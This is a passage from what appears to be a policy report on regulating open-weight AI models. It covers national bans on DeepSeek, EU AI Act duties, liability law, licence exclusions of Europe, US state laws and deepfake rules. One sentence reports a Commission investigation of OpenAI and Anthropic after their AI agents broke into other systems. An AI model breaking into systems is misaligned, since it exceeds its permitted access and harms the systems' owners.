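| Germany | 27 June 2025 | Berlin's data regulator reported the app to Apple and Google as unlawful |
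| Czech Republic | 9 July 2025 | Banned use in public administration |

R1 stayed on Hugging Face under the MIT licence, so a company in Milan or Seoul could still download it. Anyone there could also use it through Perplexity, which ran its own copy on American and European servers. The Czech cybersecurity agency exempted DeepSeek's open models from its warning if organisations ran them locally, without contacting DeepSeek's servers.

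This makes sense if the worry is personal data, because a model running on a hospital's own computer sends nothing to China. It does not help a government that distrusts the model itself. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the prompt mentioned topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. A local copy would presumably do the same.

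### Italy's month without ChatGPT

The best measurement of a national block comes from an earlier case involving a closed model. On 31 March 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, announced an order against ChatGPT over privacy and the lack of age checks. OpenAI blocked visitors with Italian internet addresses, then made changes and restored the service on 28 April.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the hourly coding output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub in Italy and other European countries. They used a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts whatever happened to everyone from what happened in the affected country:

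effect = (Italy after − Italy before) − (others after − others before)

For example, with invented numbers, if Italian output fell from 100 to 60 while output elsewhere fell from 100 to 95, the estimated effect of the ban would be a drop of 35 points, because Italian output would probably have fallen by 5 points without it. The method assumes that without the ban, Italian programmers would have followed the same trend as programmers elsewhere.

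Italian output fell by around 50% in the first two business days after the ban, then recovered. Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked at daily Google searches and use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. They compared Italy on these measures with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other countries that had tracked Italy closely before the ban. Interest in tools for getting around the block rose significantly relative to this control. They conclude that people adapted quickly but lost working time doing so.

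A 50% fall is surprisingly large for a tool that was four months old, and the estimate is based on two days. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, a follow-up by the same two economists the next year, used daily data on more than 36,000 users and found a more mixed result. Less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive on routine tasks. I therefore trust the quick recovery and the rise in searches for workarounds more than the size of the initial fall.

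An open model would be even harder to block. Italians who wanted ChatGPT in April 2023 had to disguise their location, whereas someone who wants R1 can lawfully use another company's copy. But the study covers people who write code on GitHub and know how to get around a block, while a bank or a ministry would have obeyed it.

### What governments buy

Governments have much more control over their own computers. The American defence act that President Trump signed on 18 December 2025 ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days (Sharma 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). Several US states, beginning with Texas in January 2025, had already banned DeepSeek's app from official devices.

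If a rule names only one company, a team can comply by switching to another Chinese model, for example from DeepSeek's to Alibaba's Qwen. The Senate's version of the next defence act would close this gap. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), section 1651 would bar the Defense Department from buying or using models from ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai (under its older name, Zhipu) and Tencent. It would also cover derivatives, including distilled models, that are "substantially derived" from a restricted model.

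The derivative clause could cover most of the large American open models that Hugging Face counted in the first seven months of 2026, because they were built on Chinese ones. Distillation is harder to police. If an American start-up trained its own model on a dataset in which Qwen generated a tenth of the answers, officials would have to decide whether the model was "substantially" derived from Qwen. They would depend on the developer's records, as would Chinese officials enforcing the data rules in China's own draft.

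A House bill introduced on 1 October 2026, the China FIREWALL Act, would apply to the whole federal government. Agencies would have to remove covered models and could not buy software that relies on them, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. Neither proposal had become law when Zhou wrote in mid-October. Zhou expects some effect on private firms anyway, since a company that sells to both the Pentagon and ordinary customers may not want to maintain two versions of its product.

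Supporters of early action point to Huawei. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from rural telephone networks, and the approved costs later reached $4.98 billion. But replacing a model costs far less than replacing radio masts. Sharma considers a ministry free to switch if it can retrain on an American model next quarter, though she expects switching to become harder as fine-tuned versions, tools and trained staff accumulate around one family of models.

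### Which models need a host

A rule on hosting companies would matter only for models that people cannot run themselves, which depends mainly on memory. A computer has to hold the weights, so

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Kimi K3 has 2.78 trillion weights, according to ChatSlide (2026), a software vendor that checked the files. The table uses the roughly 4.5 bits per weight in K3's file for every model.

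| Model | Weights | Memory for the weights | Smallest practical machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 0.34 gigabytes | A phone or any laptop |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 15 gigabytes | A good desktop computer |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 66 gigabytes | One server card |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 377 gigabytes | A server with several cards |
| Kimi K3 | 2.78 trillion | 1,560 gigabytes | Two servers with eight cards each |

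The model also needs working memory for the text it is processing. This adds little for the smallest model, which would need only about 1.2 gigabytes even at sixteen bits per weight, less than many web browsers use. K3's weights would fill the memory of almost a hundred laptops with 16 gigabytes each. Two servers, each with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, have about 2.26 terabytes of memory in total, which leaves some 700 gigabytes for users' text after loading K3's weights. Such servers cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and need the power and cooling of a data centre.

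A hobbyist could keep K3 on a disk and load only the experts it needs, but few people would put up with the wait. K3 activates about 50 billion weights for each token, or 28 gigabytes at 4.5 bits per weight. A fast disk reads 7 gigabytes a second, so each token could take about four seconds, and a 500-word answer about three quarters of an hour. Keeping frequently used experts in memory would speed this up, but K3 also generates long chains of reasoning before it answers, which adds to the time.

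Hosting limits would therefore have the most effect on the largest models, which few people download, and almost none on the small ones that account for most downloads. How useful the limits would be depends on the harm. The best open models at hacking are large, but people make sexual images of children, and of adults without their consent, with models well below 10 billion weights, according to NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency.

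A ban on American hosting would also leave foreign hosts in place. Feng (2026) reports in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* that K3 also runs on Alibaba's and Huawei's chips, so hosts in China would not need Nvidia's. Customers in Jakarta or São Paulo would be left with Chinese and European suppliers, and American cloud companies would lose their business.

### Kimi K3's licence

Moonshot has made its K3 model easier to restrict. The licence for the previous model, K2, was a lightly modified MIT licence that asked only the largest commercial users to display the model's name. K3's licence keeps a branding rule and adds a condition, which Willison quotes in full. Any company that sells access to models as a service, and whose revenue combined with its affiliates' exceeds $20 million over any 12 consecutive months, needs a separate agreement with Moonshot "before using the Software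 or its derivative works for any commercial purpose".

The threshold counts the whole corporate group's revenue, so nearly every established cloud company is over it. A company that meets both conditions would also seem to need the agreement to use K3 in its own business, not only to host it. Other companies can run K3 internally without paying.

In August, Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about hosting K3 and was seeking up to 30% of their revenue from it, according to a Reuters report carried in China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026).

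The American government can restrict a foreign open model more easily when hosts need a contract with its developer. According to the newsletter Interconnected, hosts could previously download a Chinese model and sell access without dealing with its developer. If the Treasury sanctioned Moonshot, an American host could not lawfully sign the agreement that K3's licence requires, and a cautious host would drop the model. Sanctioning Z.ai would affect GLM-5.2 much less, because its MIT licence requires no such agreement.

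### Entity listings and liable hosts

American officials have considered restricting Chinese models at least twice. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese laboratories to the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to export to. It also circulated a draft rule based on its powers over technology supply chains. The White House considered an executive order that would let companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for incidents. 凤凰网科技's *Kimi崛起触发监管升温，美国酝酿封堵中国模型* (2026), which summarises an Axios report of 20 July, says that officials who feared stifling innovation stopped all of these plans.

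A US government panel approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, June 2026).

K3 revived the plans a month later. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable 5 and of using advanced Nvidia chips, including some in Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions and an Entity listing. Moonshot denied copying Fable 5. Fable 5 had been public for only about 18 days when Moonshot announced K3, which gives the denial some support. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) quotes the researcher Nathan Lambert, who thinks the timing rules out much influence from Fable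 5.

The US Entity List is poorly suited to keeping a foreign model out, because it restricts what Americans send to a listed company, not what they take from it. 凤凰网科技 is therefore wrong to say that American firms would in principle need a licence to keep using a listed laboratory's technology. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025, yet American coding platforms, including Cursor and Windsurf, have integrated its models. A listing can still make it harder for a developer to buy chips, and some companies may avoid a listed developer out of caution.

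Liability for hosts would have a much more direct effect. Suppose a hosting company earns $2 million a year in profit from Chinese models and puts the yearly chance of a $500 million claim at 1%. The expected cost is $5 million a year, more than the profit, so the company would drop the models. Hosts currently pass the risk to customers. According to Just Security, Microsoft states in its documentation that it has not evaluated the models it does not sell directly, including Chinese open ones, and leaves safety testing to the customer.

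The supply-chain rule would rely on the information and communications technology and services (ICTS) programme, which lets the Commerce Department block transactions involving technology from foreign adversaries. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* describes two precedents. In June 2024 the department banned the products of one company, the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky, because Russian law could compel it to help the intelligence services. In January 2025 it banned certain technology for internet-connected cars from any supplier under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. A similar rule could bar American companies from hosting Moonshot's models, or any Chinese model that fails a published test.

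The industry published its open letter against broad restrictions on 24 July. The copy in NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* has 25 signatories, among them Meta, Microsoft, IBM and Hugging Face. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reports more than 270 by 3 August, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI. Anthropic is not on the list. The letter never mentions China, so a company could sign it without defending Moonshot. Many signatories have money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs the models and the cloud companies rent out the computers.

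The administration was divided. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, championed open weights, while other officials accused Chinese companies of copying (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026). Lawfare notes that punishing the Chinese laboratories would also hurt the American companies using their models. On the day of the letter, Uren wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) that some additions to the Entity List seemed certain. Zhou found that none had followed by 15 October and that Chinese open models remained legal in the American commercial market.

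The Commerce Department's next large step was a November rule on chips, described in CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The rule restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under an American arms embargo, including China, and requires licences for five more countries. It may slow the training of later Chinese models, but it does not stop an American company from hosting the current ones.

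### The legal case against a download ban

A ban on downloading would be the most restrictive option, and it has the weakest legal basis. Export law covers what leaves the country, and *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* calls the idea of applying it to imports puzzling. Export law also doesn't cover published weights.

The government could use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which underlies both sanctions and the ICTS programme. But the act does not let the president restrict the import of information or informational materials. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, thinks a court might treat downloading an open model as an exempt transfer of information, according to Interconnected. In 2020, two federal judges blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok, partly because of this exemption.

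Congress could pass a new law, as it did for TikTok in 2024. That law penalised app stores and hosting companies rather than users, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. The Court relied on the government's concern that China could collect data on 170 million American users. A model that runs on the user's own computer does not collect data for China, so the government would need another justification.

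Some justifications for a ban would weaken the government's case in court. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* objects that Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's positions, such as those on Tiananmen Square. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back "communist political propaganda" from abroad unless the addressee asked for it in writing. A ban based on what a model says about Chinese history would invite the same First Amendment objection. A ban based on security flaws would be safer. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights function mainly as instructions to a machine. If courts agreed, a ban aimed at hacking ability would have a fair chance.

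*Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggests that a company whose model has been copied should go to the International Trade Commission, which can keep infringing goods out of the country. This would probably fail for downloads, because a federal appeals court held in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015) that the commission's power covers physical articles, not data sent over the internet.

Enforcement would be difficult even if a ban survived in court. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* notes that companies can keep their own copies of the models. The Atlantic Council asks what would happen to an American firm already running such a model on local servers, or to a derivative hosted in Europe. Inspectors could examine the firm's servers, but the derivative would be outside American jurisdiction.

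Sharma concludes that the workable limit is on what the government buys. She points out that every restriction Congress has enacted works through purchasing, and doubts that a true download ban would be lawful. A government can refuse a product without forbidding anyone else to use it, and its contractors keep records that auditors can check. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* makes the opposing argument that code written for a start-up may later end up with a defence contractor. This is a weakness of purchasing rules, but they can partly address it by making contractors check the software they buy, as the derivative clause in section 1651 attempts to do.

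Contractors that have to give up Chinese models can find American replacements in several sizes. A small contractor running Qwen3.6-27B on a desktop computer could switch to the 27-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 3, or to OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which runs in about 16 gigabytes of memory. For heavier work, Zhou reports that the American start-up Reflection AI released Beam, which has 501 billion weights, in October. At 4.5 bits per weight, Beam needs about 280 gigabytes of memory, so it would have to run on a server.

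## Liability and legal duties for developers

A government can leave developers free to publish weights and still influence what they publish. It can let victims sue them for damages, or require them to document, test and report on their models and fine those that don't. Both approaches work only if the authorities can reach the developer. Meta and Google have offices and bank accounts in most of the places where people use their models, while a pseudonymous volunteer may have no known address.

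### When a lawsuit is a real threat

A developer that expects to pay for harm will weigh that cost against what it gains from a release. It may test the model for longer, filter dangerous material out of the training data, or keep the model closed. It can do very little once the weights are public, so liability works almost entirely by changing what developers do before release.

A developer faces the threat of liability only if a court has jurisdiction over the developer, the developer has assets that the court can seize, and the victim can prove that the model caused the harm.

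Liability is especially hard to prove with open models. The provider of a hosted model usually has records of what users asked, but Meta says in its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* that it cannot see what people put into a downloaded Llama model or what comes out. If criminals write ransomware with a downloaded model, the victim may need the criminals' computer to learn which model they used. The developer can then argue that another model would have worked just as well, or that someone else's fine-tuning had removed the safeguards.

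A rough formula combines these conditions:

expected liability = *h* × *s* × min(*D*, *A*)

Here *h* is the chance that the release leads to serious harm, *s* the chance that the victim wins in court, *D* the damages, and *A* the assets within the court's reach. Suppose three developers are about to publish equally capable models. Each model has a 2% chance of causing €400 million of damage, and each developer expects to gain €4 million from the release.

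| Developer | Assets within reach | Expected liability if victims win 25% of cases | If they win 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large domestic firm | Over €400 million | €2 million | €6 million |
| Foreign firm with local sales | €30 million | €150,000 | €450,000 |
| Anonymous uploader | None | None | None |

At a 25% chance, all three publish. If legislators make proof easier and the chance rises to 75%, only the domestic firm holds back, and people can still download a model with the same capability from either of the others on the same day. The table understates the pressure on the foreign firm because it leaves out the future sales that firm could lose.

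Supporters of liability argue that it makes developers consider harms they would otherwise ignore, and that developers know more about their models than any regulator does. The main economic objection is that developers who give weights away capture little of the benefit. A clinic in Nairobi that uses the model, for example, pays nothing for it. If developers must also pay for the harm, they may hold back models that would do more good than harm. This objection is strongest for universities and small companies, and weaker for a company like Nvidia, which earns money from chips when people run open models.

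### Europe's duties for general-purpose models

The European Union's 2024 AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model with about a billion weights typically takes that much computing to train, so the rule covers most well-known language and video models. A model that only clones voices might not be covered because its abilities are too narrow.

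| Duty | Ordinary model | Open-source model | Model with "systemic risk", open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, if the developer is foreign | Yes | No | Yes |
| A policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
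| Notification, risk assessment, testing, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025, such as DeepSeek's R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. By the approximation in the section on China, R1's underlying model took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, well below that threshold. Kimi K3, at 1.1 × 10²⁵ or somewhat more, is probably just above it.

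A developer above the threshold can try to rebut the presumption. The European Commission (2025) explains in its guidelines on these duties that the developer must show that its model does not match the most advanced ones, a standard that rises as models improve. A Chinese company whose open model trails the best closed ones by six months could therefore argue this, but it would bear the burden of proof. Developers cannot rebut the presumption by arguing that their safeguards make the model safe. This rule makes sense for open-weight models because users can remove the safeguards.

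Developers must also keep reducing systemic risk for as long as the model is in use. Moonshot could keep testing K3 after publication and warn people about what it found, but it could not repair the copies on other people's computers.

### Which licences qualify for the exemption

A model gets the open-source exemption only if its licence lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute it without paying, and if its weights, architecture and instructions for use are public. Under the guidelines, a model loses the exemption if its licence forbids commercial use, requires a separate commercial agreement, or adds conditions once the number of users passes a threshold. GLM-5.2's MIT licence and Qwen3.6-27B's Apache licence meet these requirements. K3 and MiniMax's H3 do not qualify because their licences require larger companies to have an agreement with the developer.

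Llama does not qualify for the exemption either, because companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission to use it. Willison found it credible that Meta calls Llama open source partly to benefit from the exemption. If that is Meta's plan, it is unlikely to work under the guidelines, although only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act.

The guidelines allow narrow, proportionate safety conditions, but the value of such conditions is doubtful. The Japanese model family *LLM-jp-4* has a plain Apache licence, and the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) explains that people who intend to misuse a model may ignore its licence. Honest users have to work out whether the licence permits what they want to do, and some may give up a useful project.

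The exemption also weakens enforcement against foreign developers. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, argues that requiring a European representative achieves little when the weights spread as copies. DeepSeek would not even have to appoint a representative for R1's weights, because the model has an MIT licence and is below the systemic-risk threshold.

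### Uploads, modified copies and developers who exclude Europe

Under the EU AI Act, uploading a model to a hub where Europeans can download it counts as placing it on the EU market, even if the download is free. The developer, not the hub, is the "provider" and carries the duties, wherever the developer is based. The Act requires a commercial activity, so a student who uploads a model as a hobby may be outside it. A cloud company that gives away weights to attract customers would find it harder to argue that it is outside the Act.

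Someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change is significant. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that trained the original. If Alibaba trained Qwen3.6-27B on 36 trillion tokens, training took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, and a modifier would have to use more than 1.9 × 10²⁴ to become a provider. AI Singapore's adaptation almost certainly used far less, and compressing a model takes very little computing. Nearly all of Qwen's 170,000 derivatives therefore have no provider of their own under the Act.

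This protects small developers, but the amount of computing used is a poor measure of added danger, since removing a model's refusal training takes very little. The Commission's underlying test is broader and includes a significant change in systemic risk, so the Commission could still treat someone who removed that training as the provider, if it could identify them.

A developer can avoid the duties by excluding Europe "in a clear and unequivocal way", and the exclusion must also cover use of the model in products sold there. If a company in Lyon then builds a video editor on the model and sells it in France, it becomes the model's provider and would have to publish a summary of training data it has never seen. Most companies in that position would probably choose another model.

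CEPS proposes giving duties to the hubs instead, since the files pass through them. Hugging Face has an office in Paris, so a European court could enforce those duties against it. The duties would help with the official copy and the obvious reposts, but not with mirrors in China.

### Suing over a defective product

Fines under the AI Act go to public budgets, not to victims. The main change for victims is the new Product Liability Directive, which EU countries must write into national law by 9 December 2026. It applies to products that reach the market from that date. A claimant has to prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers software, including AI systems, and lets individuals claim for injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data.

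The directive also makes claims easier to prove. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that courts can order manufacturers to disclose evidence in an understandable form. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. These rules would help a patient who received bad advice from a medical chatbot. They would do less for someone harmed by an unknown criminal using a downloaded model, because the missing evidence would be on the criminal's computer and Alibaba could not disclose it.

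It is unclear whether published weights are a product. European Union product liability law treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers, but it excludes information and "the mere source code of software", and a file of weights is not obviously a system. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is also exempt. IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024) notes that supplying software in exchange for personal data can count as commercial, but an ordinary download from a hub doesn't require any. To show that Alibaba's releases are commercial, a claimant would have to argue that it publishes weights to sell cloud services. A company that builds the model into a paid product is in a much clearer position, since it is liable for defects in the components it chose.

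If the manufacturer is outside the EU, victims can sue others in the supply chain, such as the importer. But when someone in Stockholm downloads a model file directly from a hub, there is no importer.

Many countries will miss the deadline. By late summer, Reed Smith counted three that had finished writing the directive into national law (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts, seven that had taken first steps and five with no known progress. Sweden's bill would take effect on 1 January 2027, about three weeks late, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). Until a country passes its law, a victim there generally cannot use the directive against a private company.

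The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, to make it easier to prove causation in claims that a developer was at fault. It would have helped businesses, such as a hospital that lost money to ransomware, as well as individuals. The Commission withdrew it in 2025. Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, reported that the Commission defended the withdrawal before the European Parliament in October 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes Socialists and Greens calling for a new liability act, while the centre-right argued that the AI Act was enough.

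Stanciuc also mentions that the Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents broke into other systems. Both companies sell to Europeans and run their own models, so the Commission can find them, fine them and ask for their records.

### "Does not apply in the European Union"

Some developers have responded to European rules by refusing to license their models to Europeans. The models are on public hubs, so these exclusions are a good test of the effect of a purely legal barrier.

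Meta's Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, included two models that could interpret images. Their terms granted no rights to anyone living in the EU or to companies with a principal place of business there. Meta repeated the clause for Llama 4 in April 2025, and it covered every model released in that generation because they all handle images.

Meta blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment" for its decision not to launch future open models in the EU, according to The Decoder's *Meta's future open source AI models won't launch in the EU*. For Llama 4, Meta cited uncertainty over the AI Act, according to The Decoder's *Meta releases first multimodal Llama 4 models*. In 2024, Axios had attributed Meta's problem in Europe to data-protection law and the company's wish to train on Europeans' posts, so the AI Act was probably not the only reason.

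Whether the clause applies depends on where the user lives or has its headquarters. An American company may let engineers in its Dublin office work with the models and may sell the resulting product in Ireland, but a start-up based in Dublin may do neither. Because Meta allows products containing the models into Europe, it has probably not excluded the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", and the Commission could still treat it as the provider. Meta wrote both clauses before the Commission published its guidelines.

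Tencent's exclusion is broader. The licence for HunyuanImage 3.0, which Tencent (2025) released in September 2025, "does not apply in the European Union, United Kingdom and South Korea". The licence for HunyuanVideo, from December 2024, has the same wording and forbids use of the model "Outside the Territory".

Meta backed its clause by restricting downloads. Durner, in *Multi-modal Llama EU availability*, quotes the Hugging Face notice that Europeans could not download the image models, while the small text models stayed available. A user in France with access to Llama 3 and 3.1 reported in FalconNet's *France => Access request rejected* that their request for 3.2 was refused.

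The barrier was easy to get around. A user called Ricardo started a Hugging Face forum thread after being refused an earlier Llama model. One user replied that Europeans will be rejected and recommended the copies that the repackager Unsloth offers without any check. The thread also mentions someone who got Llama 3.2 directly from Meta after being refused on Hugging Face.

A German university hospital installed the larger image model, with 90 billion weights, on its own server for its staff. *Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model* describes the model as open source and lists its ability to read images among the reasons for choosing it. The hospital may have had permission, since Meta considers requests from academic institutions case by case. The server's single graphics card had 80 gigabytes of memory, too little for the model even at eight bits per weight,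 so the hospital probably used a compressed version.

ComfyUI offered HunyuanVideo by default, so Europeans did not have to look for a copy. In *Hunyuan License*, a post on the ComfyUI forum, a European user named Arunderan asked whether he could use the model and whether he could put his videos on YouTube or sell them. He mentioned a rumour that a well-known creator had taken a video down because of the licence. The clause did not stop him from getting the model, but it made him doubt whether he could safely publish anything he made with it.

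These cases show that some Europeans used the excluded models, but not how many did. Hugging Face's public download counts don't include locations. Tencent reported over three million downloads of its open 3D models, but that figure is worldwide. An ideal study would compare downloads from France and Switzerland, which is outside the EU, before and after each release. Only Hugging Face has that data.

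Europeans who obeyed the licence also had substitutes. In the same month as Llama 3.2, Mistral released Pixtral 12B, a model that reads images, under the Apache licence, and small versions of Alibaba's Qwen2-VL were available under the same terms. Pixtral could reasonably replace the Llama image model with 11 billion weights, but not the one with 90 billion. Careful companies therefore mostly changed supplier, and Meta lost some European customers, but the exclusion did not keep the capability out of Europe.

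### American state laws

California came close to making developers liable for catastrophes that their models helped cause. SB 1047, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, take reasonable care to prevent harms such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage, and be able to shut their models down. They would also have stayed responsible for versions that others fine-tuned for less than $10 million. The state's attorney general could have sued them.

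Opponents of the bill predicted that developers would stop publishing weights. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in Fortune that nobody would release a model if they were held responsible for what others did with it and had to be able to shut it down. OpenAI's Jason Kwon warned Wiener that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave the state. Wiener replied that the bill applied to any company doing business in California, so moving its headquarters would not help. He was right about any company that wants Californian customers, which means the jurisdiction condition was met for those companies.

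Late amendments limited the shutdown duty to copies that the developer controlled, which addressed part of Li's objection. Developers remained responsible for cheap modifications made by other people. Anthropic, which had asked for changes, concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, so the competing claims about it were never tested. Given its thresholds, it would probably have had little immediate effect on open models. Llama 3.1, the largest well-known open model at the time, was trained with well under 10²⁶ operations, the threshold that the AI Diffusion Rule later used too. Meta would have had to consider the bill when planning a successor that needed two or three times as much computation.

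SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, creates no such liability for harm. It has applied since January 2026 to developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must also report serious incidents within 15 days, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. A violation can cost up to $1 million.

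New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in revenue must then publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains that Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028.

| Rule | Who is covered | What a covered developer of open weights faces |
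|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | Over 10²³ operations | Copyright policy and training summary, plus documentation if the licence is restrictive |
| EU, systemic risk | Presumed over 10²⁵ operations | Full duties, whatever the licence |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Lawsuits by the state over catastrophic harm |
| SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Published reports and incident reporting |
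| RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework and incident reporting |

The same model can face strict rules in the EU and none in California. K3, for example, is probably above the EU's threshold for systemic risk but far below the one in the state's SB 53. SB 53 may make developers more careful, but it gives them little reason to withhold a model, because they can comply and still publish the weights, and a $1 million fine is small next to the cost of training a leading model.

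Victims can also sue under ordinary American law. Graylin and Rosenwasser list Florida's suit against OpenAI over a "defective product" and note that courts have refused to give chatbots the legal protection that websites get for their users' posts. These disputes involve hosted services, whose operators usually have a record of the conversation.

### Sexual deepfakes

Laws on deepfakes used to punish mainly the people who made or shared them. Some now also target the tools used to make them, many of which depend on open models.

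In July 2026, the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to forbid companies to supply AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the ban applies to a supplier if this is the system's purpose, or if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the supplier has not taken reasonable precautions. Suppliers had until 2 December 2026 to stop, according to Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, and fines for banned practices can reach €35 million or 7% of turnover.

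For open releases, much will depend on what counts as reasonable. Under the preamble, regulators should consider how a system was released, and filtering the training data is one possible precaution. Suppliers must anticipate people getting around the safeguards "without significant technical modification". That clearly covers typing a cunning prompt into an unmodified video generator, but it may not cover adding a LoRA file trained on pornography. In that case, the ban would apply to whoever supplies the file, if regulators can identify them and treat the file as an AI system.

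The AI Act's ban on use does not cover people acting privately, so a man at home who makes sexual deepfakes of a colleague would fall under criminal law instead. A separate EU directive requires every member state to make sharing such images a crime by June 2027.

Britain has made it an offence to create intimate deepfakes of adults without consent. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, targeted AI tools designed to make images of child abuse, with up to five years in prison for possessing one. In December 2025 the government said it would ban "nudification" apps, which make people in photographs appear naked.

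In the United States, the federal Take It Down Act of May 2025 punishes people who publish intimate images, including deepfakes, without consent. It requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, but does not ban the tools used to make deepfakes.

### Did the tools become harder to find?

The best American figures come from a lawsuit under existing law. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudification sites, which had received over 200 million visits in the first half of that year. By mid-2025, his office reported that ten of them had gone offline or become inaccessible in California. But in July 2025 the publication Indicator found 85 such sites, which together averaged 18.5 million visitors a month. People who lost one site could therefore easily have found another, though the two traffic figures don't show whether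 use rose or fell, since one counts visits to 16 sites and the other counts visitors to 85.

Indicator also found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided services to 62 of the 85 sites. Courts may be unable to reach a site's anonymous owner, but they can reach those two companies, so pressuring the companies may achieve more than suing owners one at a time.

In July 2025 the American site Civitai blocked British visitors, saying it could not afford to comply with the Online Safety Act, which requires websites to assess risks and protect children. British users lost easy access to the largest collection of add-ons for image and video generators, including harmless ones for drawing styles. The generators and many of the add-ons stayed on Hugging Face.

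It is not known how many people used a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a visitor appear to be in another country, to reach Civitai. Proton, a VPN provider, reported that hourly sign-ups from Britain rose by more than 1,400% when the Act's age checks began that same week. Most of those customers probably wanted to reach pornography sites or social media, but they could also use the VPN to reach Civitai.

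Civitai's ban on models depicting real people, two months earlier, had a more measurable effect, since only a fraction of the banned models reappeared on Hugging Face. Payment companies had also pressed for the ban, so its effect cannot be attributed to legislation alone.

### Voice cloning

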